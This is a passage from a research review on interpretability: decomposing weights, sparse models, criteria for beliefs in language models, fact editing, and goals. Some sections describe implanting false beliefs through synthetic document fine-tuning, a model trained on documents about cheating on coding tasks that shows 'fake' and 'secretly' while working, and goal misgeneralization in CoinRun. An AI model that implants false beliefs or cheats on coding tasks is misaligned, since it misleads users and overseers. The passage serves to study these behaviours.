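| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small difference in loss can represent a lot of training, because language models make most of their progress early and the last improvements take most of the compute. This model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 per cent of its training. That is similar to the 10 per cent figure for GPT-4 with one layer's activations replaced, although VPD altered nearly all of its model. The comparison is only rough because the two models differ so much in size.

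VPD did much worse when the software searched longer for damaging removals. Braun and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents ruins the model's output.

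It is unclear how much this matters. Every large network contains slight overlaps between unrelated mechanisms, and a thorough search can combine many of them to produce an effect that would never occur in normal use. Requiring an explanation to withstand every such search could therefore rule out a correct one. Braun and colleagues suggest testing the removals that a researcher might want to make, but they think VPD should withstand more than it does now.

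### What the subcomponents do

Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. For example, one in an attention layer is active on punctuation and line breaks, and another on the word "it". Braun and colleagues tested whether the roles were recognisable by giving a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, then asking the model to find the odd one out. Once they ignored very low importance values, the model did about as well as it did with the features of ordinary transcoders.

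The subcomponents also fit earlier evidence that attention heads are often the wrong units. In one attention layer, most of the subcomponents that determine where the layer takes information from are spread over several heads. One pair of these subcomponents makes most of the layer's heads attend to recent tokens. When Braun and colleagues removed one member of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other subcomponents had little effect.

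Braun and colleagues also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost" through attention to the previous token. Another path detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of words such as "her" and "his". When they removed a late subcomponent on the first path, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

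Six subcomponents on these two paths are enough to produce "her" when all the others are turned off, but they can't suppress other words that the rest of the model might promote. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the six alone give it 0.895. When the software restored some of the other subcomponents in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for this kept 150 subcomponents. With those, the worst case was 0.443, still below the full model's probability, so even that set was not quite complete.

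This result matters beyond the example sentence about a princess because researchers often identify a circuit by removing the rest of the model and checking that the behaviour survives. According to Braun and colleagues, many published circuits may look small because researchers never tested them against harmful combinations of the parts they left out.

Braun and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They picked a subcomponent that is active when an emoticon such as ":)" has just begun. They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked as intended, though it also had some effect on other text.

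For comparison, the researchers trained small additions to the same weight matrix to produce the same change. Training on 947 examples worked better than the hand edit and had fewer side effects. Training on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit in the text around an emoticon but more elsewhere. The researchers had also picked this task because the model has a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which a person changed one identifiable part of a model and correctly predicted the result.

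VPD's explanations are incomplete even for the small model. The graph for "her" estimates how strongly one subcomponent affects another on one prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from it. To do that, researchers would need to describe how subcomponents combine inside the neurons, where their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

VPD has also not yet been applied to large models. Other researchers have rewritten weight matrices as products of two matrices that are mostly zeros, and used these to isolate circuits for particular tasks in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest is about 400 times the size of the model that VPD split, but isolating the circuit for one task is much easier than accounting for everything a model does.

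### Training a model to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train new models whose parts are easier to find, rather than looking for good parts in a finished model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a small part of the model, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

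In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value if the mark is double and a negative value if it is single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the position of the opening mark. It copies the value of the second neuron from there to the end of the text.
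3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

This description meets the definition of algorithmic-level understanding because it gives the parts, the format and the steps. The format is especially simple, because the sign of one number represents the kind of mark. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes by changing activations. They also found that removing only the circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks.

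In a harder task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the text so far. A high average indicates that one list is inside another. This method is less reliable on longer text because the other tokens dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

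Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as simple ones, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way. Predicting errors on new inputs is a much harder test than explaining answers a model has already given.

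Only some of the model is this clear. The nodes of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without examples of the task. In more complicated circuits, some nodes still serve several functions. Gao and colleagues closely examined three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret.

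A more serious obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. However, a larger network with the same number of non-zero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, so capability and interpretability do not always conflict.

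Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside simple functions, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single mark. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and the ordinary model had only four layers.

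According to the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Drori repeated the work on sparse models and found that the small, readable circuits could be unfaithful to the models' real computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. Their test was less severe than the one Braun and colleagues applied to the six subcomponents for "her", so they may have underestimated the sizes of their circuits.

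### How many weights have a short description

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights have a single short description that holds across all the kinds of text the model learned from.

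For each weight they sampled, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each describing when the weight matters. One function, for example, says that a weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". To test a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and calculated

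$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the function applies. The opposite test restored the weight only where the function did not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, the score on the opposite test is 0.2.

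A description passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its opposite score was at most 0.25, and it applied to no more than half of all positions. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "always". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the best description for each weight on new text. In a stricter test, they used ten more text samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

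| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. The study has two versions, and their summaries give different figures. *Individual Parameters* gives 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which matches neither column. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the ordinary ones, which matches the results on one new sample. The stricter figures are a better guide, because much of the apparent success with ordinary models disappeared when the text changed.

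The percentages also changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The true share could be higher, because the functions could refer only to nearby tokens and so could not easily describe a weight that matters whenever a sentence is about a person, or anywhere inside an open quotation.

A description that passes specifies when a weight matters, but not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Gao and colleagues' model that responds to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights had its own description, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. From all nine, a reader could learn a lot about which tokens activate the neuron, but not what the rest of the network does with its signal.

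## Beliefs: what would count as one, and how it is stored

A language model can name the capital of France whenever it is asked. Its activations from earlier conversations are gone, so the weights must hold whatever lets it answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although the belief is inactive. In a neural network, he places such standing beliefs in the weights and active ones in the activations.

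The tiger agent has both standing and active beliefs. Its estimate that its hearing is right 85 per cent of the time is a standing belief, which stays the same whatever it hears. Its active belief is the probability it assigns to the tiger being on the left, which it updates after every sound. Researchers have to search for both kinds in a trained network, and they first need to decide what would count as finding one.

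### Why a successful probe is not enough

The usual tool for reading active beliefs is a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run true and false sentences through a language model and record the activations *a* for each one. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *c* so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a + c)}}$$

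is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. If this works on new sentences, it is tempting to conclude that the direction *w* is how the model marks a sentence as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that some early truth probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts stated without negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not fix the problem.

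A probe that detected only that "Paris" and "France" belong together would mark both a sentence about them and its negation as true, so it would be right half the time. Adding negations to the training set is easy, but a probe might still detect some other property that usually goes with truth, such as being easy to check online. Even if the activations contain information about truth, the model may not use it.

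### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it performs so well, and beliefs that were mostly false would not explain that. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so they cannot use claims about free will or the economy in 2050.

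Coherence means that a model's related beliefs are consistent with each other. If the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Coherence alone is a weak test, though, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

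Uniformity means that researchers can read the representation in the same way whatever the subject. Without it, they could not use a probe trained on cities to find out what a model believes about a job applicant. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence against uniformity in language models, where the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

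Use means that the model relies on the representation, as a belief, to decide what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, then changing its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is marked as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. Such tests are harder when nobody knows the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs, but the same belief may lead them to say opposite things.

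Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained to predict the next token could still know things. They say that critics who deny this because the model only predicts tokens confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce.

### Logging beliefs and other attitudes

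Chalmers wants more than a representation of truth. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and supposes. In his example, a chess program's log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

The log has to show how active concepts combine, not just list them, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also has to show the system's attitude to a statement, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants to start a war.

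No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes "that or something else" for any something else. Chalmers would therefore restrict the log to active or important attitudes. He considers working out what an internal state represents from what normally causes it or from what it makes the system do, and he reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Causes work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and effects often leave several interpretations open.

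Existing methods produce only fragments of a thought log. A standard probe can detect only the statement someone trained it to detect, and the features from a sparse autoencoder mostly represent single concepts. Feng and colleagues (2024) combined several probes to read simple statements about a small invented world. Some probes detected names and countries, and another detected which name went with which country, so together they could produce an entry such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers expects a general thought log to take decades.

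### A thermometer and a character

A thermometer meets the criterion of accuracy but fails most of the others. It can represent 20°C, but not "it is not 20°C" or "it is 20°C and raining", so the criterion of coherence barely applies. It covers only one subject and, unlike a thermostat, does nothing with its reading. Chalmers would allow a thermostat a log with two entries, the current temperature and its target, because his broad notion of attitudes doesn't require a mind. A thermometer's log would have one entry at most.

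Beliefs are harder to identify when a model is playing a character. Suppose a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and it writes that the Earth is flat. A log based only on its output would record that the model believes this. But if researchers have found a representation that meets all four criteria on ordinary questions, and it still marks "the Earth is round" as true, the log should record that the model believes the Earth is round and has the goal of staying in character. The model may be using the true belief to play the part, for example to anticipate objections to what its character says.

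The representation might instead change with the character, in which case the model would have no stable active belief to contrast with its words. Chalmers compares models whose answers depend on the question's wording to people who have no definite belief either way, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

### Othello boards and belief states

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) had an early success in reading active beliefs. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to read which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to turn a black piece white, the network produced moves that suited the altered board. The result meets the criteria of accuracy and use, but it provides little evidence of coherence or uniformity because the network represents only Othello boards.

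The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied a case with uncertainty, training networks on text generated by hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of several states, which an observer can't see. At each step it produces a token, which the observer can see, and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities.

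One simple process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its three hidden states are "about to produce 0", "about to produce 1" and "about to produce a random digit". Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state it is in. If $\eta$ is the observer's belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token *x* the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

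For each pair of states, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the process, starting in the first state, will produce *x* and move to the second. Updating a belief with this matrix applies Bayes' rule, as in the tiger agent.

| Tokens seen | About to produce 0 | About to produce 1 | About to produce a random digit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
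| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1" the observer knows the state for certain, while after "1, 0" two states are equally likely. Both beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, so an observer who kept only the next-token prediction would predict later tokens less accurately.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. For Mess3, another process with three hidden states, the points for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this shape before looking inside a network, so it was an unusually specific prediction.

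They trained a transformer on text from Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, which had 64 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and constants *c* that best turned activations *a* into belief states *b*:

$$b \approx W a + c$$

The resulting points closely matched the predicted fractal. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the regression placed every point near the middle of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

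Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network represented more than its next-token prediction. The process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between belief states in the network closely matched those in the theory, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Distances between next-token predictions matched the network's distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

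It is more surprising that the network stores this information linearly than that it stores it at all. A network has to retain the information to predict as well as possible, but a linear map doesn't have to be able to read it. One transformer, built by hand, solves the second task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. So linear storage seems to be a result of training rather than a requirement of the task.

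These read-outs are very accurate. They also show some coherence, because different texts that justify the same belief lead to similar activations. One linear map works for every text from a process, but each network learned only one process, so the uniformity is narrow. The evidence for use is weaker, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network has a circuit that updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule.

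In 2025, some of the same researchers examined that step in small transformers trained on similar processes and concluded that attention performs an approximate form of Bayesian updating. Exact Bayesian updating processes tokens one at a time, whereas an attention layer has to combine information from all earlier tokens at once. When the researchers adjusted the theory for this constraint, it predicted the attention patterns and the shapes in the activations.

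The method is harder to extend to ordinary language. The processes in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The process behind human writing would have far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. Work by members of the same group in 2026 suggests one way a model could do so. When a process consisted of several independent parts, transformers tended to store a separate belief about each part instead of one belief about every combination. Ten parts with three states each have 59,049 combinations, but storing a separate belief about each part takes only 30 probabilities.

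### Contents a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied active contents in full-sized commercial models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for contents that a model could put into words if asked. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which says information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

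Their tool is the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate the activation's general tendency to make the model mention something from its effect in one particular text.

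For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

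The model could also use a single representation to answer several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test covering countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

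The lens can read only a small part of a concept's representation, a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but that part has most of the effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model selected an item in a category and then named it. Swapping only the part the lens could read put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when everything else was swapped instead.

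Other experiments complicate any account of belief. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the contents that the lens reads. The model then reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

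The model seems to store the passage's language in more than one place, and different tasks use different copies, so it is hard to say whether it believes the passage is in Spanish or in French. A researcher who tested only what the model reports would find strong evidence that it uses the representation, but would miss the representation of Spanish that guides its writing. A log that allowed only one belief about the passage would leave out one of these two facts. This makes the altered model's beliefs harder to call coherent, and it suggests that a single ordinary belief can be stored in several separate places.

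The lens does well on uniformity, because researchers apply the same matrix at a given layer whatever the subject. The swaps are also good evidence of use, at least in reports and flexible reasoning. But the lens does not show what the model takes to be true. When researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens picked up "orange", though the model presumably did not believe anything new about oranges. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how those concepts are related. Chalmers wants a thought log to fill this gap between concepts and complete statements.

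Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Claude while it played 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly just before its reply. They did not rank highly when Claude spoke as itself, or in the model before developers trained it to act as an assistant. The model therefore seems to represent that it is playing a part, but this isn't evidence that it also keeps a separate record of its own opinion on what the character is discussing.

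Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the study, comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Anthropic's researchers while the report was still changing, and their questions prompted some of the later experiments.

### Finding and editing a stored fact

To study standing beliefs, researchers have to look at the weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model. They first used causal tracing to estimate where the model stored the fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted the activations for "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. Apart from places near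 the final output, restoring activations had the strongest effect in certain middle layers.

ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward layer as a kind of lookup table. An input *k* that represents the Eiffel Tower produces an output that leads later layers to "Paris". To change the fact, researchers find an output *v* that leads to "Rome" and alter the matrix so that *k* produces it. In simplified form, the new matrix is

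$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. For other inputs, the output changes in proportion to the input's overlap with *k*, so an input perpendicular to *k* gives the same output as before. The full method also uses statistics about other inputs to disturb other facts as little as possible. The change is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, the same form as one of VPD's subcomponents.

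The edited model produced text that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to travel there. The edit therefore affected more than one sentence, which is some evidence of use. But Chalmers reports that the edit was fragile. Given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, the edited model did not complete it with "the Eiffel Tower". Edits could also depend on particular words, so that an edit for "cheese" did not carry over to the French "fromage". On these results, the edited model fails the test of coherence, because someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would also believe that Rome had the tower.

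Hase and colleagues (2023) edited facts at different layers and compared the results with tracing. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and they could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had not located it. ROME's success therefore does not show that tracing had found where the model stored the fact.

One likely explanation is that the two methods test different things. Tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an answer after a disruption. An edit only has to add a strong enough signal to the residual stream to change the answer, and edits at many layers can do that. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights stored the original belief.

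### Implanting a belief with documents

Developers can also try to change a standing belief by training a model on more text, without having to choose which weights should store the new claim. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that treat a claim as true, and developers train the target model on them. To make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, they might use invented travel guides, news reports and letters from tourists.

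Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models believed facts that researchers had implanted in different ways. They checked three things:

- whether the model applied the fact in related contexts, such as rough numerical estimates several logical steps away from it
- whether the belief survived when the model examined its own answer or someone challenged it directly
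- whether linear probes found that the model represented the fact in the same way as its genuine knowledge

To run this kind of test on the relocated tower, a researcher might ask the model how long the train from Naples to the Eiffel Tower takes. A model that had only learned to repeat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might give a journey time to Paris.

Simple prompting and direct edits to a model's internal mechanisms failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often succeeded, and the resulting beliefs behaved much like genuine knowledge. But beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. This is probably because such claims conflict with much else the model has learned, and the documents replace only part of it.

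These tests correspond fairly well to three of the four criteria. Applying a fact in distant reasoning is evidence of use, surviving a challenge requires some coherence, and sharing a representation with genuine knowledge is a form of uniformity. Accuracy is harder to apply because an implanted fact may be deliberately false. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's representation of truth to be accurate in general, not every individual belief. Researchers can therefore check a probe on ordinary facts and then use it to look for a false belief. If the probe marks the false claim as true, that is better evidence that the model believes it than the model's words alone.

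The challenges in these tests also begin to address whether a belief lasts, which the four criteria leave out. Herrmann and Levinstein decided not to require stability over time because they thought it unclear how stable a model's beliefs should be during training, when its weights are changing. They also expected a deployed model to revise some beliefs as it read new text. But a belief that disappears after one sceptical question is of little use for predicting what a model will do.

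Gurnee and colleagues used their lens on a model that had trained on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. When the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly in the lens's output, even before any reinforcement learning. A comparison model that hadn't trained on the documents showed almost none of these words. The documents had changed the model's standing knowledge and clearly affected what was active during unrelated work. But we can't tell from the words alone whether the model believed that cheating was common, expected to cheat or wanted to.

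## Goals: what would count as one, and where it might be found

A model that predicts cheating and a model that has cheating as a goal may have the same words active inside them. To tell them apart, researchers have to decide what counts as a goal. Writers on AI use the term in three senses, which are easy to confuse because they often apply together.

A training objective is the score that training uses to adjust a network, and the finished network need not contain it.

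A predictive goal is whichever goal best predicts what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of making predictions the intentional stance, in which an observer treats the system as having beliefs and desires, then works out what it would be sensible for it to do. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure in 2024, based on how well an assumed utility function predicts the system's behaviour.

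A system has a stored goal when it represents an outcome internally and that representation steers its choices. The target temperature in a thermostat's memory is an example.

### A heat-seeking cart and a coin-collecting agent

Suppose a cart has a heat sensor on each side that drives the opposite wheel. When the left side is warmer, the right wheel turns faster and the cart turns left, towards the heat. Nobody trained the cart, so it has no training objective. Saying that it wants to reach the fire predicts its path well, even when someone moves the fire, but nothing in the cart represents arriving at a fire. If a sheet of glass is in the way, the cart will press against the glass and won't steer around it.

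The coin agent is a neural network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

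| System | Training objective | Predictive goal | Stored goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking cart | None | Reach the heat | None |
| Thermostat | None | Keep the room at the set temperature | A number in memory |
| Coin agent | Reach the coin | Move right | Unknown |

The agent's goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to move right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 runs, and every time it went through and kept going.

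The researchers also looked at the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards, so anyone who treated the critic as the agent's stored goal would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

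Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem, because the result could look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent's small advantage could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely removed the error. Placing the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of Langosco and colleagues' training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication by a different group, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

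Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal version of the intentional stance. It compares how probable a system's path would be if the system were pursuing some goal from a list with how probable it would be if the system were following some arbitrary rule. On a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The heat-seeking cart would presumably pass this test in an open room, so the test detects predictive goals, not stored ones. It also needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

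### Why choices cannot separate belief from goal

An observer of the tiger agent could not tell a smaller penalty from greater trust in its hearing. This problem is general. An agent that maximises expected utility rates each act *a* by adding up its utility in every possible state *s*, weighted by the probability of that state. Take any other set of probabilities $p'$ that gives no possible state a probability of zero, and define new utilities:

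$$u'(a,s) = u(a,s)\,\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The new probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_s p'(s)\,u'(a,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Every act therefore has the same expected utility under both pairs.

For example, a delivery robot can take a short route over a bridge, take a long route or stay at its depot. One version of the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bridge being open and 0.2 to it being closed. Another assigns 0.5 to each, so its utilities are the first version's multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the bridge is open and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it is closed.

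| Act | Utility if open, if closed | Expected utility at (0.8, 0.2) | New utility if open, if closed | Expected utility at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10, −20 | 4 | 16, −8 | 4 |
| Long route | 3, 3 | 3 | 4.8, 1.2 | 3 |
| Stay | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both robots take the short route. One is fairly confident the bridge is open and would strongly dislike finding it closed. The other has no idea whether it is open, but minds a closed bridge less and values a quick trip more.

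New evidence does not make the two robots choose differently if both interpret it in the same way. Suppose a traffic report says that the bridge is open, and such a report is three times as likely when the bridge is open as when it is closed. The first robot's probability that the bridge is open rises to about 0.92, and the second's to 0.75. The short route is now worth about 7.7 to the first robot and 10 to the second, and the long route is worth 3 and 3.9. Both of the second robot's values are 1.3 times the first's, so the two robots still rank the routes in the same order.

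If we assume that utility depends only on the result, we can rule out the second robot. The long route takes it to the same place at the same time whatever the state of the bridge, yet it values the trip at 4.8 in one case and 1.2 in the other. Economists who infer probabilities from choices usually assume something like this. The assumption is reasonable for delivery robots, but we can't confirm it from their choices.

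Real agents also make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with whatever biases the person has. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because for every behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

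The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly irrational.

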